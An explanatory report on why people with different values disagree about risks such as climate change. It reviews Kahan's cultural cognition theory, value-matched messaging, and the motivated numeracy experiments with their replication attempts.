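# Fitting risk information to the listener's values: does it reduce biased reasoning?

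## Why people with different values disagree about risks, and what has been proposed

People with different values often disagree about facts, especially facts about risk, such as how dangerous climate change is, whether a vaccine is safe, or whether private gun ownership raises or lowers crime. Since the 1980s, researchers in anthropology, law and psychology have tried to explain why people divide over these questions according to their moral values. Some have also proposed that people inclined to reject scientific evidence will judge it more fairly if it is presented in a way that does not threaten their values.

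The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) reports that 2015 to 2025 were the eleven hottest years on record, and that 2025 was about 1.43 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. Two Americans might read this and explain it differently, though neither has looked at a temperature record. One, who runs a small firm, resents regulators and thinks the country has lost its respect for authority, suspects a natural cycle. The other, who thinks big companies have too much power and that society should look after its weakest members, takes the figures as more proof of what fossil fuels are doing.

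People's politics predict fairly well whether they think humans are the main cause of global warming. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), a survey of 3,524 US adults, 75 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic attributed warming mostly to human activity, compared with 21 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican. Party is only a rough measure of values, and it doesn't fully account for these views. About four in ten Republicans under 30 think humans are the main cause, compared with 8 percent of those aged 65 and over.

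A lack of information does not easily explain the gap. If it did, acceptance would be expected to rise with education in both parties, but in the same survey it rises only among Democrats, from 63 percent of those with a high school diploma or less to 90 percent of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans it stays near one in five at every level of schooling, and the most educated are more likely than the least educated to name natural patterns as the cause (48 percent against 29).

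The division was not always there. In the early 2000s, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high*, majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents all agreed that human activity was the main cause of warming. So a theory has to explain how a question of fact comes to divide people by their values.

### Ways of life and the dangers they pick out

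The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed the cultural theory of risk in their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*. It starts from the idea that people are committed to some picture of how society should run. Douglas arranged these pictures along two dimensions. "Group" is the extent to which people depend on one another and act together instead of fending for themselves. "Grid" is the extent to which rank, sex, age or office settles what a person may do. An army regiment is high on both, while a commune where everyone takes turns at every job is high on group and low on grid.

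Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, later put the theory in a form that surveys can measure. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, he draws two claims from the earlier work. The first is that calling an activity hazardous blames the people who do it and justifies restricting them, so a way of life benefits when its rivals' habits look dangerous and its own look safe. The second is that people tend to adopt the perceptions of risk that support the way of life they favor.

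Pollution was the main example. Individualists have a motive to doubt that industry does harm, because accepting that it does would lead to limits on commerce. People who value hierarchy doubt it too, because they take environmental alarm to mean that those in authority are incompetent. Egalitarians already see commerce as a source of unjust inequality, so they readily believe that industry does harm. Douglas and Wildavsky therefore saw a quarrel about emissions as part of an "ongoing debate about the ideal society".

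Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold beliefs that support their group's way of life because those beliefs sustain the group. Many social scientists distrust this form of explanation because it seems to credit a group with intentions. Kahan looks for the cause in individuals. A person who breaks with her group on a charged question may lose standing among people she cares about. This gives her an unconscious motive for identity-protective reasoning, which means crediting the evidence that keeps her in good standing and dismissing the rest. Kahan uses the term "cultural cognition" for the broader tendency to form beliefs about risks and other disputed facts that fit the values of one's own group.

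### Measuring a worldview

To test this theory, researchers need to measure a person's values without asking about the risk itself. Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, made the first attempt around 1990, using a separate scale for each way of life. Kahan objects that a person can then score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory makes no definite prediction about what such a person will fear.

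Kahan's worldview scales give each respondent two scores, based on how strongly they agree with a series of statements. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale corresponds to grid. Agreeing that "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" moves a respondent toward hierarchy, while agreeing that discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem moves them toward egalitarianism. The individualism–communitarianism scale corresponds to group. Its individualist items include "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", and its communitarian items include the view that society must make sure everyone's basic needs are met. A short version uses six statements per scale.

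The two scores together define four types of people, two of which come up often in the research. A hierarchical individualist favors clear social roles and respect for authority close to home, and wants distant government to stay out. Kahan's example is the cowboy in the Marlboro advertisements, who resents interference with his ranch but runs it by strict rank. He worries little about the methane from his cattle but a good deal about moral disorder. An egalitarian communitarian wants fewer distinctions of rank and more shared responsibility, and readily believes that industry endangers the public.

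These labels do not match the original theory exactly. *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024) describes the older scheme, in which high grid with weak group produces the fatalist, who thinks unseen forces run human affairs. Kahan unapologetically puts the cowboy in the fatalist's place, saying he never understood how fatalism could be a group's way of life.

A more serious difficulty is that the scales are American. Douglas complained of this, and Kahan expects that his items would perform poorly in translation. He replies that the underlying values may exist everywhere even if the questions that reveal them differ from place to place. That is reasonable, but the new questions still have to be written. In *Cultural worldviews and climate change*, Xue, Hine and colleagues gave Dake's and Kahan's items together to 515 residents of Beijing, and the answers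 fell into four dimensions, not two. Borozdina and colleagues tested a different set of cultural-theory questions in Arkansas and Seoul. The hierarchy items were not internally consistent in Seoul, and the scales as a whole predicted environmental concern less well there.

Where the scales do work, they can show how strongly values predict perceived risk. In *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions*, Xue, Hine and colleagues (2014) pooled results from 15,660 people and found that those who scored higher on egalitarianism perceived more environmental risk, with a correlation of r = .25. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measurements move together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes along with variation in the other, which here is about 6 percent.

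For hierarchy and individualism the correlations were −.18 and −.17, or about 3 percent of the variance each, and Xue and colleagues call the effects "quite modest". Kahan reports that worldviews predict many risk beliefs better than education, income or ideology do. Both can be true, because a weak predictor can still be better than the others. The party gap on climate is much larger, equivalent to a correlation of about .54 in Pew Research Center's figures if the two parties were equal in size. But climate is one unusually divided issue in one country, whereas the pooled studies cover many hazards and several ways of measuring values. The readers at breakfast therefore represent American climate politics fairly well, but not how people in general think about risk.

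### What Kahan proposed

In *Fixing the communications failure*, a short comment published in *Nature* in January 2010, Kahan argued that experts usually respond to public doubt by supplying more sound data and trusting the truth to win out. He thinks this makes people resist harder when the truth threatens their values, and he suggests two techniques to use instead.

One proposal is to present information so that it affirms the audience's values rather than threatening them. On his account, individualists resist evidence of climate change because they assume that the answer must be limits on industry. They would probably view the evidence more favorably if they knew that the possible responses include nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate system), which they associate with human resourcefulness. Likewise, egalitarians who distrust nanotechnology (the engineering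 of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules) might be slower to dismiss evidence of its safety if they heard that it can help protect the environment.

The other technique is to have experts with diverse values vouch for the evidence. People feel safer considering a claim when they know a knowledgeable member of their own community accepts it. Kahan's example is the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. A spokesperson whom the public recognizes as a traditional parent might weaken the association between vaccinating schoolgirls and condoning teenage sex.

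Kahan acknowledges that research on controlling cultural cognition lagged behind research on its causes, and he says only that the techniques "may help". He writes that science needs better marketing so that the public can consider the best available information with an open mind, not so that people will accept any particular conclusion.

### What a communicator can match

In this report, a value-matched message is one whose framing, argument or messenger has been chosen to fit the audience's values. Framing means changing how information is presented, or what it is linked to, without changing the information itself. A surgeon frames a single fact by telling a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation rather than that 10 percent die. Most value-matched messages fit this definition of framing only loosely. For example, two articles may report the same climate finding, but if one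 calls for nuclear power and the other for pollution controls, the articles as a whole contain different information.

A communicator can propose a remedy that fits the audience's values, as in Kahan's nuclear example. This makes sense if people are prone to solution aversion, meaning they doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the remedy proposed for it. Alternatively, the communicator can keep the same remedy and evidence but have someone the audience regards as one of its own present the evidence.

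Moral reframing, which comes from a separate line of research, means arguing for a position by appealing to the moral values of people who usually oppose it. Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists classify moral concerns into moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the binding values because they hold a group together, and conservatives on average endorse them more than liberals do. An environmentalist addressing conservatives might therefore talk about keeping the nation's rivers pure and say less about harm to the vulnerable. Such arguments often concern what people should support rather than what is true, so an experiment can show that one increases support for a position without showing that it changed anyone's beliefs about a risk.

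Messages can be matched to a group or to an individual. Targeting means preparing one version for a group, such as a leaflet for hunters, based on what its members tend to share. Tailoring means fitting the message to one person using information about that person, such as her answers on the worldview scales. Writers on communication often blur the two. Alan Leshner, who chaired a US National Academies committee on the subject, advised communicators to "tailor" messages to specific audiences, which is targeting in the stricter sense. The difference matters because views vary within a group. In Pew Research Center's survey, 31 percent of moderate and liberal Republicans accepted that humans cause warming, against 14 percent of conservative ones, and a message aimed at "Republicans" reaches both. Kahan's panel of diverse experts avoids the problem because everyone gets the same message and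 can find a congenial expert on the panel.

### Agreement, polarization and discrimination

Prejudice in reasoning here means crediting or dismissing evidence according to whether its conclusion suits one's group, not hostility toward other people. Kahan opens his comment with an experiment from the 1950s in which students from two colleges watched the same film of a football game between their schools. Students from the offending team's college reported half as many illegal plays as the other students. Being slow to change one's mind is not prejudice in this sense, and neither is distrusting a source with a bad record. The sign of prejudice is that a person's opinion of the quality of a piece of evidence reverses when only the conclusion is reversed.

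Leshner's first advice at a National Academies colloquium was to choose a goal before a strategy. Research on value-matched messages has at least three possible goals, and success at one can be mistaken for success at another. Suppose that 80 percent of egalitarian communitarians and 30 percent of hierarchical individualists accept some claim about a risk, and that the two groups are the same size. A message that raises both figures by five points increases overall agreement with the claim, but polarization, the gap in belief between groups with opposing values, stays at 50 points. If a different message moved the groups to 65 and 45 percent, polarization would fall to 20 points while average agreement stayed at 55 percent.

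Neither result would show that anyone had reasoned better. To show that, researchers need to measure discrimination, meaning the ability to accept sound evidence and reject unsound evidence. They might show people a careful study and a badly flawed one that reach the same conclusion. If a message raises acceptance of the careful study from 50 to 60 percent and of the flawed one from 30 to 40, people have become more willing to accept both studies but no better at telling them apart.

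Kahan's stated aim of open-minded consideration belongs with discrimination. But in his longer account he concludes that people who see a solution they like become disposed to believe in the problem, which is a claim about agreement. He says himself that the choice of remedy has no logical bearing on whether the earth is warming. Someone who accepts the warming because she likes nuclear power may be right, but liking nuclear power is no better a reason to believe in it than disliking regulation is to doubt it.

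Experimenters usually report the size of a message's effect in one of two ways. The first is the standardized difference, d, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Psychologists conventionally call d = 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, it means that about 58 percent of the people who saw the message scored above the average of those who did not, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect. The second is the difference in percentage points. If 40 percent of the comparison group accept a claim and 43 percent of those who saw the message do, the effect is 3 points, or three more people in every hundred. An advocate could also correctly describe this as a 7.5 percent increase.

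## The theory: how a value-matched message is supposed to work

Kahan's proposal rests on an argument about incentives. In *Making Climate-Science Communication Evidence-based*, he points out that nothing one person does as a consumer, voter, donor or participant in conversation is big enough to change the risk that she or anyone she cares about faces. So the owner of the small firm, who suspects that warming has a natural cause, won't make the climate worse by being wrong. But her friends and customers will notice if she adopts the other side's position, and the penalties can range from shunning to the loss of a job. Kahan therefore thinks it is individually rational for her to interpret the evidence in whatever way keeps her in agreement with them.

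Everyone else has the same incentive. When they all follow it, groups with different values come to disagree about the facts, and democratic governments become less likely to adopt policies that fit the best evidence. Kahan calls this the "tragedy of the risk perception commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding one more animal.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the firm owner belongs to a group of one million people. Every other group in her country already accepts some sound piece of evidence about a risk, and the government will act on it only if her group accepts it too. Good policy would be worth 200 points to each citizen, and disagreeing with one's own group costs 50 points in lost friends and business. Her payoffs are then:

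| | The rest of her group rejects the evidence | The rest of her group accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| She rejects it | 0 | 150 |
| She accepts it | −50 | 200 |

If her change of mind raises the chance of good policy by one in a million, it is worth 200 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0002 points, to her (the table leaves this out). She would lose 50 points by changing her mind while the rest of her group rejects the evidence, so she does better to reject it too. The same is true for each of the others, so they all end up with 0 points when they could have had 200.

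As the right-hand column shows, the firm owner loses only by departing from her group, whereas a herder gains from an extra animal whatever the other herders do. If her group came to accept the evidence, the same wish to belong would keep her accepting it, without anyone having to care less about their friends. This is why Kahan asks for communication that lets people in every group credit the best evidence and still belong.

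The penalty depends on what other people hear her say, so she could avoid it by keeping her real opinion to herself. Kahan answers that the motive is unconscious and shapes what she believes as well as what she says. That may be true, but it is a psychological claim that the incentives alone don't establish.

The incentives also don't explain why most risks never divide people in this way. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, give the examples of power lines, antibiotic side effects, and tumors from mobile phones. No group treats a belief about antibiotics as a sign of membership, so the 50-point penalty doesn't apply, and people mostly believe what the scientific evidence supports. Kahan and colleagues call the divided cases "pathological" and blame the hostile meanings that have become attached to those risks.

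Kahan uses local planning as an example of people accepting the same science when there is no penalty for dissent. In 2011 Florida's Republican-controlled legislature passed a law that got cities and counties working on protection from rising seas. Officials there insisted that new nuclear facilities at Turkey Point stand higher than originally designed. They relied on the same scientific models that Florida senator Marco Rubio found too unconvincing to justify national limits on emissions. Kahan argues that people deal with local flooding as property owners and taxpayers, which are identities they share. But a homeowner in a flood zone also has something to lose by being wrong. Both the penalty for dissent and the consequences of a mistake have changed, so the example can't show which change made the difference.

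### Two channels

If hostile meanings are the problem, a communicator has to attend to them as well as to the facts. Kahan and colleagues describe this as communicating on two channels. Channel 1 carries the information, in a form ordinary people can follow. Channel 2 carries its cultural meaning, which is what accepting it would imply about a person. People infer that meaning, mostly without noticing, from cues such as the speaker's apparent values, the pictures, and the kind of story that surrounds the facts. A report on carbon dioxide has a different meaning next to a photograph of smokestacks than next to a drawing of a machine that removes carbon from the air.

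A message fails if either channel fails. An accurate, clearly written article will not persuade readers who feel that agreeing with it would estrange them from their community. If an article suits their values but contains no sound evidence, they have no good reason to accept it.

Channel 2 is harder to get right than it sounds. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a short explanation of the model from Kahan's research group, the framing has to convey congenial meanings to everyone who receives the message. Geoengineering, for example, may appeal to hierarchical individualists but strike egalitarians as permission for industry to carry on as before. Sending each group its own version avoids this problem only if neither group sees the other's.

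### Three models of the person judging a risk

Channel 2 matters only if people judge risks by their cultural meaning. Kahan contrasts this view with two older ones, most fully in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*.

The "rational weigher" model comes from economics. It holds that people, over time and on the whole, handle information in a way that maximizes their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a worker takes a dangerous job if the wage makes up for the danger. In this model, any fear the worker feels results from the calculation and plays no part in it.

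The "irrational weigher" would like to do the same but lacks the information, time and computing power. Such a person relies on gut feelings and mental shortcuts, which lead to predictable mistakes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes from this that politically insulated experts should decide how to regulate risk.

Kahan's own model is the "cultural evaluator". When told that an activity is dangerous, she often responds to what it would mean for society to treat it as dangerous, and whether that would honor or insult her values, instead of weighing costs and benefits. Her emotions help her to see this. Kahan borrows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea that emotions are judgments of value. For example, someone who grieves is recognizing the worth of the person who died.

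The three models lead to different predictions about the same message. Kahan and colleagues derived these predictions for an experiment in which everyone first read one of three news stories and then the same alarming climate study. In one story, scientists responded to the study by calling for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for more investment in geoengineering. The comparison group read about a town board and its traffic lights.

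A rational weigher would notice that both climate stories show independent scientists taking the study seriously, which is a reason to trust it. Readers of either story should therefore credit the study more than the comparison group does and be at least as worried about the climate. Irrational weighers should credit the study less and worry less, because the call for stricter limits makes them anxious and they relieve the anxiety by dismissing the study. Geoengineering adds the false hope that technology will take care of everything, so people who read about it should be the most dismissive. Some scientists have wanted to play down geoengineering because of this danger, which they call "moral hazard".

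Unlike these two predictions, the prediction for cultural evaluators depends on the reader's values. The story about emissions limits should lead hierarchical individualists to dismiss the study and egalitarian communitarians to credit it. The geoengineering story should divide the two groups less. Because the groups move in opposite directions, the average rating of the study should hardly change.

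Sunstein has objected that the third model isn't really a separate one. As Kahan and the psychologist Paul Slovic report in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, he regards cultural cognition as largely a result of people's limited powers of reasoning. On this view, someone with no time to study the climate asks what people like her think as another mental shortcut. The disagreement is testable. If people follow their group as a substitute for understanding, those who understand more science should need to do so less, and their views should converge. If people follow their group to protect their standing in it, those who are good with evidence should be better at finding support for their group's position, and they should disagree with each other more than other people do.

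### Other ways it might work

In the same essay on climate communication, Kahan asks which strategies would get people out of the commons problem and replies, "I refuse to answer." His reason is that psychology offers more plausible mechanisms than can be true, and only testing will show which ones are. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations besides his for how people come to accept unwelcome evidence or arguments.

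Solution aversion, as Campbell and Kay (2014) describe it in *Solution Aversion*, is a reaction to a threatening remedy rather than to the problem itself. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Troy Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014).

Solution aversion resembles Kahan's account of individualists and regulation, but Campbell told VICE News that the effect is about personal ideology, not group membership. The two accounts predict different reactions from a libertarian whose friends are all environmentalists. On Campbell's account, she should doubt the climate evidence because she dislikes regulation, whatever her friends think. On Kahan's, her need to protect her standing with those friends should push her toward accepting it. Solution aversion also gives no reason to expect a new messenger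 to help if the remedy stays the same.

Feinberg and Willer (2019), in *Moral reframing*, explain the effect of moral arguments mainly by a perceived match between the argument and the listener's moral convictions. People hold these convictions so firmly that they find it difficult to discount an argument that appeals to them, even when it supports a policy they would normally oppose. A conservative who rejects an equal-rights argument for same-sex marriage might reconsider on hearing that gay Americans are "proud and patriotic Americans". The match may also make an argument feel more familiar and so easier to take in.

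Feinberg and Willer expect the change to come from the side that the message targets. In most of the studies they review, people who already supported the policy did not change their views, perhaps because their support had little room to rise. If that holds generally, a successful moral argument raises average support as it narrows the gap between the two sides. In Kahan's model, the two groups can move toward each other without changing the average.

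Self-affirmation theory is about a person's sense of her own worth. *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) starts from the idea that beliefs can be valued sources of identity. A supporter of the death penalty may cling to the belief that it deters murder because that belief is part of being a conservative, and evidence against it then feels like an attack on herself. But self-worth has many sources. If she has just been reminded that she is a good friend, she can more easily accept losing an argument about deterrence.

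A self-affirmation exercise has to remind people of something they value that is unrelated to the issue. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues had students write about a trait or value that mattered to them, such as a sense of humor, but excluded religion and family values because these might bear on the death penalty. Self-affirmation is therefore not a value-matched message, because it makes readers better able to face the evidence without making the evidence less threatening.

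Older research suggested that an exercise that raises self-worth might make people more stubborn. People with high self-esteem had proved harder to persuade, presumably because they were surer of their opinions. Cohen and colleagues reply that an affirmation on an unrelated subject makes the disputed belief less important to how a person feels about herself. If they are right, Kahan's advice to affirm the values at stake carries a risk. A climate article that opens by praising free enterprise might reassure individualist readers, but it might also remind them of the identity that makes them resist its message.

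Self-affirmation is also hard to explain with the commons argument. Writing about her sense of humor won't stop the firm owner's customers from avoiding her. If the exercise still makes her more open to evidence, she was protecting her opinion of herself at least as much as their opinion of her. The two motives may be connected. In *Going Along Versus Getting it Right*, Binning, Brick and colleagues note that people often conform to their group's opinion even when the evidence suggests that the group is misinformed, and look for part of the explanation in people's need to see themselves as good.

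Trust in people like oneself is the simplest of the four. Nobody can personally check most scientific claims, and Kahan and colleagues say that both experts and laypeople depend on networks of trust to learn whom to believe about what. A messenger who is like the listener may persuade because she seems honest, or because her example shows that someone can accept the evidence and still belong to the group.

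The effect of trusting the messenger is easy to mistake for the effect of a moral match. A conservative who reads that pollution makes the country impure may conclude that a conservative wrote the message and trust it for that reason. Feinberg and Willer accept that this may be part of how reframing works. Researchers could separate the two effects by attributing the same argument to a known opponent. Feinberg and Willer doubt that liberals would listen to a fairness-based case for military spending from the conservative broadcaster Sean Hannity, so they seem to think that the argument needs a messenger the audience will tolerate.

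### What happens to weak evidence

These explanations differ most in what they predict about bad evidence. Suppose a newspaper reports a badly designed study that exaggerates how fast the seas will rise, together with a plan for new nuclear plants. If hierarchical individualists were resisting because of solution aversion, the plan gives them one less reason to doubt the study. That reason was unrelated to the study's quality, so they should become more willing to believe it, just as they would a good study. A moral match should have the same effect, because an argument can be comfortable and hard to discount without being sound. Trusted messengers can pass on mistakes as easily as truths, unless people trust them partly for their ability to tell the two apart.

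Of the four explanations, only self-affirmation gives a direct reason to expect readers to get better at telling strong evidence from weak. A reader who has stopped defending herself should be free to look at how the researchers did the study. She should then accept strong evidence she dislikes and become more critical of weak evidence she likes.

Kahan's theory could predict either less bias or a new bias, depending on what Channel 2 is meant to do. Kahan and colleagues sometimes write of neutralizing the hostile meaning. They believe that ordinary people judge evidence well when nothing is distorting their judgment. If so, neutralizing that meaning should help readers accept the good study and reject the bad one. Elsewhere they write that people of diverse values must all see solutions they find congenial. A congenial meaning could replace a bias against the study with a bias in its favor.

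### Kahan's standard of success

Kahan and colleagues say the proper measure of the two-channel strategy is its success in "abating antagonisms in meaning" that drive people with different values apart when they consider the same evidence. They don't count a group's greater willingness to credit a study as success, much less its agreement with a particular conclusion.

An ordinary persuasion trial, which compares average agreement with and without a message, is therefore a poor test of the theory. A message can reduce polarization, as Kahan wanted, but look like a failure because average agreement stays the same. A message can also persuade people and still fail by his standard. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitude* (Kodapanakkal et al.) reports that moral frames persuade people but also make them see the issue as more of a moral one, which could leave the two sides angrier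 than before.

Survey answers are also hard to interpret. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan argues that what people call their beliefs about climate change help them both to use scientific knowledge and to enjoy membership in a community. When a hierarchical individualist ticks "disagree", she may be telling the researcher which side she is on. If she ticks "agree" after reading a message that fits her values, that doesn't show that she has learned more about the climate.

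Kahan and colleagues also say that one more piece of evidence need not shift either side's position much, and that people should converge on sound science over time. That is reasonable, but it means that almost no disappointing result from a short trial would count against the theory. They do commit to one prediction, that the geoengineering story should reduce polarization over whether the climate study is valid, and they call this the "decisive test".

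Even the gap between the two groups' ratings of the study measures antagonism only indirectly. It would shrink if egalitarians lost confidence in a sound study, and two groups can rate a study alike while remaining just as hostile to each other. A more direct test would be to ask hierarchical individualists how their friends would treat someone who accepted the evidence, and see whether the message changed their answer.

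## Surveys and reasoning tests: do values bias the way people judge evidence?

Value-matched messages are meant to reduce biased reasoning, so it matters whether people reason the way Kahan describes. Kahan expects the people who know the most science to be the most divided, whereas Sunstein's view implies that they would be the least divided.

### Science literacy and the climate gap

For *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults in January 2010. Each person rated the risk that climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). They also answered eight questions about basic science, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In one problem,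 a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Only 12 percent worked out that the ball costs five cents.

Hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. Concern rose slightly with skill in science and numbers among egalitarian communitarians (r = .08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (r = −.12). The two groups therefore differed most among their most skilled members, as Kahan had predicted. Their views of nuclear power showed the same pattern.

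The gap in concern widens only slightly as skill rises. Based on the published regression coefficients, the predicted gap between a fairly strong hierarchical individualist and an equally strong egalitarian communitarian is about 4.7 points if both are one standard deviation below average in skill. It is about 5.6 points if both are one standard deviation above average. Values and skill together account for 30 percent of the variation in concern, and letting the effect of values depend on skill raises that only to 31 percent. The survey is good evidence that scientific knowledge doesn't close the gap, but weaker evidence that it widens it.

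The study also measured people's conclusions but not how they reached them. People who know more science may also follow politics more closely and know better what their side thinks, or they may simply have read more of the articles their side recommends. Kahan and colleagues call their interpretation provisional and ask for experiments to test it.

The pattern does not extend to science in general either. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook examined a range of supposedly partisan scientific issues and found very little partisan disagreement on most of them. People who reasoned better tended to hold more pro-science beliefs. The low level of disagreement fits Kahan's view that only a few risks become signs of group membership, and it means that climate change is a poor guide to other scientific issues.

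### One expert, two conclusions

An experiment can go further than a survey by changing the conclusion of a piece of evidence while keeping everything else the same. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman did this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), with about 1,500 American adults. They asked each person to imagine a friend who was undecided about an issue and planned to read a book on it. Participants saw the book author's photograph and qualifications, which included a doctorate and a professorship at leading universities and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They also read an excerpt, which was randomly assigned to take one side of the issue or the other.

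When the author called climate change a serious danger, 88 percent of egalitarian communitarians agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23 percent of hierarchical individualists did. When the same author, with the same degrees, said the danger was unproven, more than 80 percent of hierarchical individualists agreed that he was an expert, compared with about half of egalitarian communitarians. The groups' judgments of authors writing about nuclear waste and handgun laws reversed in a similar way.

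If people do this in ordinary life, both sides can sincerely believe that most experts agree with them, because each side counts mainly the experts who do. Since the author's position was assigned at random, the position must have changed how people rated him. It is harder to say whether changing a rating in this way is a fault in reasoning.

### The skin-cream problem

Reading a table of results has a correct answer, unlike judging an expert. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment and asked what it showed. In one version, some patients with a rash used a new skin cream and others did not.

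| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 84% |

Patients did worse with the cream than without it. As McGill University explains in a guide to the problem, the two groups differ in size, so the reader has to compare percentages. The cream seems to work if the reader compares only the raw counts, because 223 is much larger than 75 or 107.

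Other participants saw the same four numbers in a study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Suppose crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 of the other cities and fell in 21. These figures favor the ban, because crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with a ban and 84 percent of those without one, although the ban can seem at first to have failed because 223 is so much larger than the other numbers. Swapping the column headings reverses the correct answer.

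Kahan expected people who are good with numbers to use that skill selectively, a pattern called "motivated numeracy". A liberal who sees the 223 gets an unwelcome first impression, so she looks again and, if she is good with numbers, finds her mistake. A conservative likes the first impression and stops there, however good he is with numbers.

Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75 percent solved the skin-cream version but 57 percent solved the handgun version. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare partisans whose side the handgun data supported with partisans whose side it contradicted. The first group was more likely to answer correctly, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy.

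Numerate partisans did much better than less numerate ones on welcome data (by 21 points for conservatives and 32 for liberals) but hardly better on unwelcome data. The numerate were an estimated 20 points more divided, but the margin of error was 16 points either way, so the true figure could easily have been quite small.

### What happened when others tried it

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people favored interpretations of the data that suited their beliefs, but did not find that numerate people did this more than others. When participants had to consider competing interpretations before answering, the numerate were more likely than others to choose a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether the study was a convincing replication, and the researchers who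 first reported the effect have argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers can't test it.

Later studies were larger. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, tested 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the ideological gap. But another team reproduced the effect in Australia.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, addressed the complaint about samples by recruiting 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each person saw the original numbers attached to one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

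People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them by almost exactly the same amount whether it suited them or not. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was larger among the less numerate half, who did 19 points better when the answer suited their politics, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. This difference was not statistically significant.

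Stagnaro and colleagues provide the best single test so far, and it separates two claims that readers of the original study often treated as one. People seem to read data somewhat in their own side's favor, but the results did not support the more alarming claim that being good with numbers makes this bias worse.

Not every study finds that values bias the way people judge evidence. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) showed 1,114 people tables of data about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, even though these subjects bitterly divided the parties at the time. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) reports that people did favor climate studies that fitted their attitudes. More numerate people were better at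 telling the results of two invented studies apart, but the test of whether they favored their own side more was inconclusive.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the original problems to 1,000 online workers. Numeracy didn't increase the effect of political identity, but it did increase the effect of people's prior beliefs about the question. This happened even with the skin cream problem, where nobody's standing with friends was at stake. The result is tentative because only about half of all answers were correct, which is what guessing would produce, and Stagnaro and colleagues tested for the same link between numeracy and prior belief and didn't find it. But it raises the possibility that people in these experiments are relying on their opinions about guns rather than protecting their membership in a group.

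### The rival explanation: different starting points

The original handgun experiment contains a hint of this. Participants with average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many people across the political spectrum already expected a ban to be ineffective. If expectations can affect answers that much without party loyalty, they might also explain some of the difference between the parties.

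Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, shows how this could happen without bias. Suppose the owner of the small firm thinks there is a 20 percent chance that warming is dangerous, and her egalitarian neighbor thinks there is an 80 percent chance. Both hear from a scientist they know nothing about. Before he speaks, each thinks he is equally likely to be an expert, who is right about such questions 90 percent of the time, or a fraud, who is right half the time by chance. He then says that warming is dangerous.

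Given the owner's beliefs, a real expert had only a 26 percent chance of saying so (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), while a hack had a 50 percent chance. She should now put the probability that the scientist is a real expert at 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or 34 percent. Given her neighbor's beliefs, a real expert had a 74 percent chance of saying so, and the probability that the scientist is one rises to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50), or 60 percent. If he had called warming harmless, the owner would have put that probability at 60 percent and the neighbor at 34 percent.

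Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman found the same reversal, and a yes-or-no question about his expertise would produce opposite answers. Neither person wanted a particular conclusion, so a judgment that changes with the conclusion is not enough to prove prejudice.

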